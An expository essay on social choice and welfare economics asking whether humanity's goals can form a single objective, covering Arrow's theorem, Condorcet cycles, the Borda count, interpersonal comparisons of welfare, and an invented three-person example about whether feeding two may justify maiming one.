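# Can humanity's goals be put into a single objective, and may a good for everyone be bought at a severe cost to a few?

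## What would it mean to give humanity a single objective?

A single objective for humanity would be one ranking of all outcomes from better to worse, or one number for each outcome, and everyone would be expected to choose so as to bring about the better outcomes. Moral philosophers have long asked whether such an objective exists, and whether anyone could construct it from what billions of different people want or need. It is also a technical question in two branches of economics. Welfare economics evaluates the ways a society might share out its resources. Social choice theory studies how to combine individuals' votes, preferences or welfare into a collective decision, often by proving theorems.

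Suppose a plan would give everyone on Earth enough to eat but leave one person severely and permanently harmed. People with a single objective could decide by checking whether their objective ranks the world with the plan above the world without it. How far they should trust the answer depends on what went into the ranking. It may also depend on how the harm comes about, which a ranking of outcomes can easily leave out.

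### What the objective could be built from

A "single objective" for humanity can mean a ranking built from people's own rankings, a sum of their welfare, or a goal that everyone endorses, and these three are easy to confuse.

The least informative basis for a single objective is people's preference orderings, which rank options without showing how strongly a person prefers one to another. Kenneth Arrow gave the standard definition in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), and it has two conditions. For any two options x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both (a tie). And if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The options are whole states of society, which Arrow describes down to the goods in each person's hands, the work each resource does and "the erection of statues to famous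 men". People may rank these states by any standard they like. Arrow calls a ranking by one's own consumption a matter of tastes, and a ranking that also takes in one's general standards of fairness a matter of values. He thought values were what mattered for a social ranking, but he saw a difficulty. Formally, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds is no different from his distaste for other people's religion on another continent, so counting one and ignoring the other is already a value judgement.

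A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's preferences or welfare into one social ranking. When the inputs are preference orderings, the familiar candidate is majority voting between pairs of options. But an ordering doesn't show how much a person would lose, so majority voting counts a small loss the same as the loss of everything. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) imagines a proposal to take half the income of a country's poor minority and give it to everyone else. A majority might well vote for it. If the minority shrinks to one person who loses almost everything, the case becomes that of Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

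Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It is richer material, and harder to get. If w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second's, and so on for n people, the simplest objective is the sum

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

and the best outcome is the one with the largest W. The sum makes sense only if a unit of one person's welfare is worth the same as a unit of another's, so it requires interpersonal comparison: a judgement that one person's welfare, gain or loss is greater than another's. Preference orderings contain no such judgement. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates two uses of a social welfare function. Orderings may be all that a voting method needs. A planner who wants to know which outcome is better for people may have good reason to use more, as the economist Amartya Sen argued.

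What people prefer can also differ from what is best for them. INET's essay describes a father who leaves the whole family fortune to his only son, with the full agreement of his daughters. Everyone in the family prefers this option, but if the money would do the daughters more good than it does their brother, dividing it would produce more total welfare. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time may also come to want little, and report more contentment than their circumstances would suggest. Anyone who builds an objective must decide whether to follow what such people want or what would make their lives go better.

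The word "utility" causes the most confusion here because writers use it in two senses. In older writing it usually means happiness, or the tendency to produce it. In modern economics it is often only a number that represents a preference. The most informative version is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which assigns a number to each outcome based on a person's choices between gambles. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to none, and we assign 1 to full recovery and 0 to none. If the patient is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of full recovery and a 30 percent chance of none, then partial recovery gets 0.7. This adds to the ranking by showing where partial recovery falls on the scale between the other two outcomes.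 But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer. A second patient's full recovery would also get a 1, so we can't tell from these numbers which patient gains more.

The third project starts from agreement. Its best-known model is the general will, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). INET's essay interprets it as a common good that takes shape as people encounter one another and change their minds, and that differs from both the majority's decision and the sum of what individuals want. A goal that everyone endorses has an authority that a calculated total lacks, because nobody can complain that others chose it for them. But such a goal usually settles far fewer questions. Nearly everyone can endorse ending hunger while disagreeing about what to give up for it, so sharing that goal does not settle whether the world with the plan is better than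 the world without it. Only agreement on the entire ranking would amount to a single objective in the strict sense.

### Three ways to end up with the cost

The severe harm in the plan could reach its victim in quite different ways.

Someone may go without help when a rescue team with one boat goes to the larger group, or when a health service spends its budget on a cheap treatment for thousands and has nothing left for one patient whose treatment is very expensive. The harm comes from the illness, not from the health service, though the money spent elsewhere might have prevented it. Somebody loses whatever the health service decides, so the patient can object only that it weighed the claims wrongly. The dispute is about aggregation, which means letting benefits or harms to different people add up, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one.

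Someone may instead be made to bear the cost, as the child in Omelas is. The others could leave the victim alone, and they gain by not doing so. Many people who would accept the health service's arithmetic reject this, and they can do so without disputing the numbers. They appeal to a constraint, a moral bar on treating a person in a certain way even when it would do more good. Anyone who argues for constraints has to explain why it matters who causes a harm and for what purpose, a question that the argument about rescue boats does not involve.

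Others may instead ask the person to accept the sacrifice. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people who can relieve starvation at a small sacrifice to themselves have a duty to do so. If the person agrees, the objection to force no longer applies, but there is still the question of how much a person can be morally required to give up. For example, a person may be free either to donate a kidney or to refuse, though no one may take it without consent.

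An argument that succeeds in one of these cases can therefore fail in another. Showing that a million small benefits outweigh one great loss would settle whom the boat should reach, but not whether anyone may injure a bystander to produce the benefits. A firm ban on injuring bystanders gives no guidance about the boat, and neither argument settles when a rich person may stop giving. Defenders of a single objective can respect these differences by including an outcome's history in its description, so that "Cal lost a leg in an accident" and "others took Cal's leg" count as different outcomes with different ranks. Welfare alone then no longer determines the ranking. INET's essay notes that formal work on rights already includes procedures in the ranking alongside results.

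### From Bentham to the social welfare function

Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of the sum in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that the community is a "fictitious body" and that its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". Something is in a person's interest when it adds to their total pleasure or reduces their total pain. Bentham thus adds within each life and then across lives. An action or law conforms to his principle of utility when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to diminish it, and in that comparison one huge loss counts the same as many small losses with the same total. He did not think he could prove the principle, because he held that whatever is used to prove everything else cannot itself be proved.

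Arrow saw this as a break with a tradition going back to Plato, in which the social good exists regardless of what anyone desires and philosophers are best placed to find it. Bentham and his followers built the social good from the good of individuals. Their method needed interpersonal comparisons of well-being, which the economist Lionel Robbins attacked in the 1930s as unverifiable and so unfit for science. Many economists fell back on a weaker standard, associated with Vilfredo Pareto. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher socially. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

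That standard gives very little guidance on policy. Arrow's example is a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, the government could abolish the tax, redistribute some income, and leave everyone better off. But many different redistributions would do this, each better for different people, and the Pareto principle does not rank them. It also cannot settle whether to adopt the hunger plan if the person who would be harmed prefers to avoid the harm.

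Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round the difficulty. He suggested preferring x to y if the winners under x could compensate the losers and leave everybody better off than under y, even if they never pay. The obvious ethical problem is that the losers may get nothing. Tibor Scitovsky also found a logical problem, which is that the test can rank x above y and also y above x.

In 1938, Abram Bergson proposed making the missing value judgements explicit. His social welfare function assigns a number to each complete state of society, and the aim is to reach the highest number that technology and resources allow. Paul Samuelson clarified and defended the idea in 1947, and economists came to call it the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function. It brought logical order to the subject but didn't settle any dispute about who should get what. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) point out in *The news of the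 death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* that Bergson and Samuelson required the function to respect the Pareto principle and otherwise left its shape open. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the function was useless for making policy decisions.

Arrow then used the name "social welfare function" for something different. If three people rank three options, with ties allowed, each has 13 possible rankings, so there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible patterns. Samuelson insisted that Bergson needed a social ranking only for the pattern the people actually have, whereas Arrow wanted a rule that gives one for every pattern. The difference is smaller than Samuelson believed, since on his own account the actual pattern could be any of the 2,197. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, the real disagreement is that Arrow required the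 social rankings for different patterns to be consistent with one another in certain ways, and Bergson and Samuelson did not. Most of social choice theory has since used the term in Arrow's sense.

Other economists doubted that such a function described anything. James Buchanan wrote in 1954 that voting and the market both rest on a philosophy of individualism which "presumes no social utility" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He argued in 1988 that the values of individuals are the only values that exist. In *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy* he treats the state as a set of rules through which individuals act together, and declines to discuss any theory that makes it more than that. Sen began his 1970 book on social choice with a joke in the same spirit, likening the optimisation of an arbitrary objective function for a society to "singing romantic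 songs about an abstract motherland".

Buchanan and Bentham both deny that the community is anything over and above its members. Bentham infers that its interest can only be the sum of theirs, while Buchanan infers that it has no interest to maximise. Their shared premise does not settle which of them is right. A ranking of outcomes need not express anyone's wishes. For example, a doctor who judges that one patient needs help more than another is not reporting what the ward collectively wants. Institutions also make choices that affect everyone, according to INET's essay, whether or not society has aims of its own, and people can still ask which choices are better. Sceptics can, however, ask what gives the objective its authority. If it belongs to nobody in particular, its defenders owe the person who bears the cost a reason to accept it.

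### The size of the good, and an invented example

The plan that feeds everyone is imaginary, but hundreds of millions of people do go hungry. The World Health Organization (WHO 2026), one of five United Nations agencies behind the annual hunger report released on 21 July 2026, estimates that 645 million people were hungry in 2025, or 7.8 percent of the world's population. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, gives the range around that estimate as 608 to 696 million. The 2025 total was nearly 14 million lower than in 2024 and 43 million lower than in 2022, but still 61 million higher than in 2019.

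Governments had agreed to end hunger by 2030. For that year, the agencies project about 511 million hungry people if energy and fertiliser markets recover quickly from the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, and 522 million if the disruption lasts. Without the conflict, they projected 503 million. Even the higher figure may be too low, because it does not fully allow for a strong El Niño or recent aid cuts, according to FAO's *SOFI 2026* (2026), the Food and Agriculture Organization's account of the same report. These figures measure chronic undernourishment. Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary, explains that acute hunger in humanitarian crises has been getting worse. Some of the worst-affected places lack recent data. The remedies FAO lists, such as social protection and open food markets, take money and political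 effort, but none requires mutilating anyone.

A small invented case illustrates the moral question. Ann and Ben are hungry, while Cal is well fed. Ann and Ben can make Cal pay for their food, and they have three options. The numbers represent welfare, and higher numbers mean better lives.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | What happens to Cal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Full plan | 9 | 9 | 2 | The plan maims Cal for life |
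| Partial plan | 4 | 6 | 8 | Cal pays a tax |
| No plan | 1 | 2 | 9 | Cal loses nothing |

The table puts three people's lives on one scale, so Ann's 9 under the Full plan and Cal's 9 under No plan describe lives that go equally well. This is an assumption, since no one has measured these lives, and some economists would say no one could. The numbers also don't determine what the three people prefer. If each cares only about his or her own life, Ann and Ben rank the Full plan first, the Partial plan second and No plan last, and Cal ranks them in reverse. But Ann might find it intolerable to eat if that meant sacrificing Cal's body, and put the Partial plan first even though her own life would go worse under it.

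The last column matters too. The three rows of welfare numbers could stay the same if Cal had already lost the use of both legs in an accident, and the Full plan spent on food the money that would have paid for the cure. They could also stay the same if Cal offered to undergo the injury so that Ann and Ben could eat.

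## Can people's rankings be combined into one ranking?

Building a single objective from people's rankings requires the least information, because nobody has to judge whether Ben's gain is larger than Cal's loss. The obvious way to combine the rankings is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that this method can fail to produce a ranking, even if each person's own ranking is consistent.

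Suppose that humanity consists of three blocs of equal size, which have to rank three goals: ending hunger, curing disease and halting climate change.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Hunger | Disease | Climate |
| Bloc 2 | Disease | Climate | Hunger |
| Bloc 3 | Climate | Hunger | Disease |

Blocs 1 and 3 put hunger above disease, so hunger beats disease by two to one. Blocs 1 and 2 put disease above climate, so disease beats climate, also by two to one. A single ranking would therefore have to put hunger above climate, but blocs 2 and 3 put climate above hunger. Each goal loses to another by two to one, so whichever goal the world adopted, two thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative.

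A world assembly with these preferences could still reach a decision by voting in stages, but whoever set the order of the votes would determine which goal it chose. If the assembly votes first on hunger against disease and then puts the winner up against climate, climate wins. If it starts with disease against climate, hunger wins, and if it starts with climate against hunger, disease wins.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, points out that the same cycle can arise even when all citizens sincerely judge which option best serves the common good. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of people and options grew, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

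### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. The now-standard version of his list has five requirements for a social welfare function on a given set of people and options.

- Universal domain: the function gives a result for every possible combination of individual orderings.
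- Ordering: the result always meets the same two conditions as an individual's preference ordering, so it may contain ties but never gaps or cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two combinations of orderings, society also ranks x against y the same way in both. Nobody's opinion of a third option can make a difference to this pair.
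- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares, whatever the options and whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no function meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, two or more. Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except ordering, because its results can form a cycle. With only two options, no cycle is possible, so majority voting meets all five.

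Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements, not self-evident truths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). He wanted a universal domain because people choose a rule before they know what everyone's preferences will be. He thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could reject weak Pareto. He first defended ordering as part of rational choice. Buchanan objected that this transferred a property of individual choice to a society. Arrow then gave a different reason, that ordering stops the result from depending on the path taken to it. In the assembly that votes in stages, the result does depend on the path.

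Non-dictatorship is the least controversial condition, though a "dictator" in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, a conformist who adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator, although he only follows. Universal domain rules out such coincidences, because if any combination of orderings can occur, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else disagrees with him.

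### How the conditions lead to a dictator

The three blocs also provide most of a proof. It works by showing that any group of two or more people who can impose their ranking on society contains a smaller group that can do the same.

Suppose society ranks hunger above disease whenever all the members of some group do and everyone outside it ranks disease above hunger. Now let the members rank hunger first, disease second and climate third, and let everyone outside rank disease above both of the other goals. Society ranks hunger above disease by assumption, and disease above climate because everyone does. By ordering, it must then rank hunger above climate. The argument assumed nothing about how the outsiders rank hunger against climate, and by independence, what people think of disease can't affect this pair. So society ranks hunger above climate whenever the members do, even if everyone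 else objects. Repeating the argument with the goals in different positions shows that the group is decisive, meaning that society adopts its members' shared ranking of any pair, whatever everyone else thinks.

Next, any decisive group with at least two members can be divided into two smaller groups. Suppose the first has bloc 1's ranking, the second has bloc 2's, and everyone else has bloc 3's. Both smaller groups rank disease above climate, so society does too. If society ranks hunger at least as high as disease, it must also rank hunger above climate, which only the first group does. Otherwise, society ranks disease above hunger, which only the second group does. In either case, one of the smaller groups has prevailed over everyone else on one pair, so by the previous argument it is decisive on every pair.

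Weak Pareto makes the whole population a decisive group. We can divide this group, keep a part that is decisive, and divide again. Since the population is finite, repeating this leaves one person, who is a dictator. Any function that meets the first four conditions therefore violates the fifth.

The problem shown by Condorcet's cycle thus extends well beyond majority voting. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2025) proves that for any rule without a dictator, a straightforward procedure will find a pattern of preferences that leads to a contradiction, just as Condorcet's pattern does for majority voting.

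### What it costs to give up a condition

Dropping non-dictatorship would make one person's ranking the objective for everybody, which nobody proposes. The other conditions are more negotiable.

A universal domain is unnecessary if some combinations of preferences will never occur. Suppose people disagree only about how much of a budget to spend on reducing hunger. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always produces a ranking. The top-ranked amount is the favourite of the median voter, with as many voters preferring less as preferring more.

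Preferences are single-peaked only if everyone sees the options as points on the same line. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of Condorcet's three options makes all three of his rankings single-peaked. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle option last, but each of these three options is some bloc's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Discussion may help people agree on what the line is, even if they still disagree about which point on it is best. Results from experiments with deliberative polls, which record people's preferences before and after they discuss an issue, fit this idea, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more evidence.

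Preferences are least likely to fit on a line when the question is who gets what. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's (1999) Nobel lecture, uses the example of dividing a cake among people who each care only about their own slice. Suppose instead that Ann, Ben and Cal are dividing six loaves of bread, and each wants as many as possible. The first plan gives Ann three loaves, Ben two and Cal one. The second gives them one, three and two, and the third gives them two, one and three. A majority prefers the second plan to the first (Ben and Cal), the third to the second (Ann and Cal), and the first to the third (Ann and Ben). Sen adds that voters may be close to unanimous about a national outrage such as a famine. So majority voting may well endorse ending hunger and then cycle in the same way among plans for who should pay for it.

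We could also relax the ordering condition. A partial ordering leaves some pairs of options unranked, and the simplest version ranks x above y only if everyone does. It never contradicts itself, but it leaves all three blocs' goals unranked. We could instead count every disagreement as a tie. Suppose one person ranks climate, hunger, disease and another ranks disease, climate, hunger. Then hunger ties with disease and disease ties with climate, but climate comes above hunger because both people rank it higher. In an ordinary ranking, those two ties would mean that climate and hunger tie as well. The strict preferences still never form a cycle. But this relaxation helps very little, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if the other conditions hold, there must be a group of oligarchs who decide whatever they agree on, and each of whom can stop society from ranking x above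 y by preferring y. If the oligarchs are all of humanity, one objector can prevent society from ranking any hunger plan above doing nothing.

Weak Pareto is harder to give up, except when a unanimous preference rests on beliefs that can't all be true, as when two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Sen has argued that weak Pareto can also conflict with giving each person the final say on certain private matters. But the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions without it include one that gives the same ranking whatever people want and one that always reverses a particular person's preferences, and neither combines people's preferences in any useful sense.

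### The Borda count and the case against independence

Most familiar voting methods give up independence. The best known of these that uses full rankings is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, and society ranks the options by their totals. The three blocs' cycle becomes a three-way tie, because any three voters, one from each bloc, give every goal a total of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points.

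Suppose a committee has five members. Three rank hunger first, disease second and climate third. The other two rank disease first, and only their order of hunger and climate will change.

| How the two members vote | Hunger | Disease | Climate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disease, hunger, climate | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| Disease, climate, hunger | 11 | 12 | 7 |

In both rows, three members prefer hunger to disease and two prefer disease to hunger. Yet hunger wins in the first row and disease in the second, because two members moved climate above hunger. This violates independence and also lets members cheat. If the first row gives the two members' real preferences, they can get disease adopted by falsely ranking hunger last. When critics raised this problem, Borda is supposed to have replied that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval advocates of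 similar methods, had recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and rid themselves of their sins.

It is unclear whether this counts against the Borda count or against independence. Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, replied that independence also excludes preferences about options that are available. Under independence, the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore in the American presidential election of 2000 could not have depended on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and his support was as easy to observe as theirs.

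The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a deeper objection to independence, based on fairness. If one person has ten apples and two oranges and another has three apples and eleven oranges, the division is free of envy when neither would rather have the other's basket. To check, we need to know how each ranks the current division against a swap of baskets. Under independence, we can't use that information to decide whether to move an apple and an orange from one person to the other, because the swap is a third option. So a social ranking can't take envy into account without violating independence. Fleurbaey's argument seems to me much stronger than the defence from observability, at least for judging outcomes rather than running an election.

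Voters could also give each option a grade instead of a rank. If five people grade a hunger plan excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, its median grade is acceptable, and society can rank all plans by their medians. Another plan's grades don't affect this one's median, and Arrow's other conditions, restated for grades, also hold if the number of people is odd and at least three. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover such methods. But people must mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". If their standards may differ without limit, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

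### No popular will, or too little information?

William Riker, an American political scientist, used Arrow's theorem in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) to attack populism, the idea that a democracy's laws should express the will of the people. According to Dowding's *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), Riker's first argument was that the theorem shows there is no general will. Ingham's *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013) quotes his conclusion that populism fails not because it is immoral but "merely because it is empty". Riker did not recommend dictatorship. In an extract on Cafe Hayek, he calls the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century the main defence against populist excesses, and hopes that public awareness of social choice theory will provide another.

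Mackie challenged Riker's evidence by arguing that cycles of majority preference are rare in practice. Dowding found this powerful against Riker's empirical claims, but found Mackie's account of Riker's theoretical errors less convincing. In a 2018 paper, Ingham explains why the rarity of cycles may not be an adequate reply to Riker. He imagines an election in which decent, well-informed citizens deliberate carefully and vote sincerely, and officials count every ballot correctly. B wins, but a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If an outcome is legitimate only when no majority prefers an alternative, no result of this election could be legitimate, even though nobody has done anything wrong. A principle of legitimacy must hold even in unlikely cases like this one, just as a moral principle must hold in imaginary dilemmas.

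Ingham's argument is persuasive against the view that a popular will must always exist and that every legitimate decision must express it. It is less persuasive against the more modest view that people sometimes share a preference and sometimes do not. The three blocs have no common view about which goal should come first, but that doesn't show that a population which almost unanimously wants to end a famine has none.

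Sen drew a different lesson. He argued in his Nobel lecture that votes are a poor source of information about how well a society is doing, because people who do not vote have welfare too, and because ballots contain no comparisons of one person's welfare with another's even if everyone votes. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his 1998 award, assuming nothing about such comparisons "precluded saying anything worthwhile about inequality". Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if we measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as we can't compare those measurements between people, but even limited comparisons of welfare can remove it.

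Riker and Sen could both be right, because Riker was writing about what votes reveal and Sen about what someone would need to know to judge which outcome is better for people. Elections may reveal no will of humanity, and there may still be a fact about whether more people would live well under one plan than under another. Sen's diagnosis matters more for a single objective, because the lack of information he identified causes trouble even where majorities do not cycle.

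### The majority for the Full plan

Ann, Ben and Cal show this very clearly. If each of them cares only about his or her own life, their welfare numbers give these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Full plan | Partial plan | No plan |
| Ben | Full plan | Partial plan | No plan |
| Cal | No plan | Partial plan | Full plan |

The preferences are single-peaked, with the Partial plan in the middle, so Black's result guarantees a consistent ranking. The Full plan beats each of the others by two votes to one. The Borda count also puts it first, with 7 points to 6 for the Partial plan and 5 for No plan. The majority ranking has no cycle of the kind that worried Condorcet, but the plan it puts first leaves Cal maimed.

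Cal's welfare under the Full plan is 2. If it were 7, the plan would harm him only slightly, and if it were minus 50, his life would be a torment. In all three cases he ranks the Full plan last, and Ann and Ben rank it first. Any rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result whether the harm to Cal is minor or unbearable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that a vote between two options maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they have at stake, but rankings don't include that information.

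If Ann's conscience leads her to rank the Partial plan first, she and Cal outvote Ben, and Cal is saved. Rankings can reflect moral concern for a victim, but that concern changes the result only if enough people feel it. If a million people gain and two are troubled by the harm to the victim, the result is the same as before.

Arrow's conditions together prevent a rule from treating the choice between maiming Cal and taxing him differently from a choice between two taxes. Independence alone would allow this, because it lets society use different standards for different pairs of options. But the first step of the proof shows that, under all the conditions, a group that gets its way on one pair gets its way on every pair, regardless of what the options are. As Sen emphasises, Arrow never assumed that a rule must ignore the nature of the options; this requirement follows from conditions that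 look harmless individually.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what can happen when a method for combining rankings ignores what the options are. In one world, Paul is destitute and Peter is rich, and a transfer from Peter to Paul would let Paul eat. In another, Paul is the rich one, and the same transfer would let him buy another Bugatti. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both worlds, so a method that uses only the pattern of preferences must approve both transfers or neither.

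All this counts against building humanity's objective from rankings alone, using a rule that must work whatever people want. It doesn't prove that outcomes can't be better or worse overall. The theorem also doesn't apply to the kind of ranking Samuelson defended, which covers only the preferences people actually have. But whoever draws up such a ranking still has to choose between the Full plan and the Partial plan, and the three people's rankings don't include the facts about Cal needed to choose reasonably.

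## Can one person's loss be measured against another's gain?

The welfare table can be used to compare Cal's loss under the Full plan with Ann's and Ben's gains only if all three lives can be measured on one scale. Since the 1930s many economists have denied that anyone could justify such a scale, and those who accept one disagree about what it should measure.

### Robbins's challenge

In the early 1930s most English economists accepted an argument for taxing the rich to help the poor. The more people have of something, the less they value one more unit of it. An extra pound therefore means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, as long as production does not fall much. Robbins (1932) replied that the first premise concerns only one person at a time. It implies that a man puts his thousandth pound to a less important use than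 his tenth, but not that his thousandth pound matters less than somebody else's tenth.

Robbins thought that claims about one person's preferences were scientific because observers can test them. If they disagree about whether A prefers bread to something else at a given price, they can ask A or watch what he buys. But he thought they had no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A blood test, he wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Asking won't help either, since A and B may each claim to be more satisfied, and neither can look into the other's mind.

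People compare one person's satisfaction with another's every day, but their assumptions differ so much between times and places that Robbins considered them conventions. When Western democracies set taxes, they assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Someone from another civilisation might insist that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. Robbins's readers could call this hateful, but he thought they could not prove it wrong. He also argued that even if economists could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to adopt it.

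Bentham himself doubted that one person's happiness could be added to another's. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears. Robbins believed that his own doubts about such comparisons only restated what most economists already thought, but according to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, reactions in the journals were largely negative. The profession began to move toward Robbins's view in 1939, when Kaldor and John Hicks, two former members of his circle at the London School of Economics, started to build a welfare economics without interpersonal comparisons.

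Arrow took a more extreme position than Robbins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Robbins, in his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, called the practical implications of the dispute very slender. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes him as saying that political calculations that do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He wanted economists to keep assuming that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and to admit that their reason was more ethical than scientific. Mises Wire belongs to an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, which rejects such comparisons altogether, so there is no obvious reason it would soften Robbins's position.

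Robbins's argument is much stronger against exact figures than against all comparison. If being unable to look into B's mind stopped A from judging whether B is in more pain than he is, it should also stop him from knowing that B feels pain at all. In practice people judge what others feel from their behaviour, their circumstances and the biology they share, and on that evidence a meal does more for a starving person than for someone who has just eaten. Being hard to test does not make a claim a value judgement. But this kind of evidence could not show whether Cal's loss is 6 or 12 of Ann's units, and the choice between the Full and Partial plans can depend on that.

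### What the numbers have to mean

In 1970, Sen asked which statements about welfare are meaningful, and then which social rules need only those statements. Three kinds of statement matter most. The first compares levels, as in "Cal is worse off under the Full plan (2) than Ann is under the Partial plan (4)." The second compares differences, as in "Cal loses more (6) than Ann gains (5) when the Full plan replaces the Partial plan." The third compares a level with zero, as in "Cal's life under the Full plan is still above some fixed point," perhaps the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

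Sen defined which statements are meaningful by specifying which changes to the numbers representing people's welfare leave the facts unchanged, just as switching from centimetres to inches leaves everyone's height unchanged. A social rule must rank the options the same way before and after any such change.

| What we can compare between people | Permitted changes to the numbers | Rules this allows |
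|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretch and shift each person's scale separately | Dictatorship |
| Levels | Any change that preserves order, the same for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
| Differences | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount, then add any amount to each person's | The sum |
| Levels and differences | Multiply by the same positive amount and add the same amount for everyone | The sum, maximin, leximin |
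| Levels, differences and zero | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive amount | All of these, and priority to the worse off |

If we can't compare welfare between people at all, we may double all of Cal's numbers and leave everyone else's alone. His welfare under the Full plan, the Partial plan and No plan then changes from 2, 8 and 9 to 4, 16 and 18. He ranks the plans as before, and if the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he also makes the same choices between gambles. We therefore can't tell from his choices which set of numbers is right, a problem that *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* also identifies. But the plans' totals change from 20, 18 and 12 to 22, 26 and 21, so the Partial plan moves into first place.

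This is why Arrow's problem remains even if we can measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another. To rank two plans by welfare, a rule uses two numbers for each person. By stretching and shifting Cal's scale, we can turn his 2 and 8 into 2 and 2.001, or into 2 and a million. A rule that must give the same answer whichever scale we use can rely only on the fact that he is better off under one plan than the other, which we already knew from his ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, set out the result that if such a rule also satisfies weak Pareto, and small changes in welfare never make its ranking jump, then it ranks plans by one person's welfare alone.

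### The sum, the worst off and priority

Once we allow comparisons between people, there are several acceptable rules, and they disagree about Cal.

| Rule | Full plan | Partial plan | No plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of welfare | **20** | 18 | 12 |
| Welfare of the worst-off person (maximin) | 2 | **4** | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | **7.41** | 7.28 | 5.41 |
| Sum of logarithms | 5.09 | **5.26** | 2.89 |

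Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off. It is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied his principle to goods such as income, not to welfare. Leximin works the same way but breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Both rules rank the Partial plan first, because the worst-off person has a welfare of 4 under it and only 2 under the Full plan.

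Maximin needs only comparisons of welfare levels, so replacing 2 and 4 with 2 and 400 would not change the result as long as the order of all the numbers stayed the same. But it gives Cal less protection than it appears to. If the injury left him with 5 instead of 2, he would still lose nearly half his welfare, yet maximin would favour maiming him because the worst-off person would have 5 under the Full plan, compared with Ann's 4 under the Partial plan.

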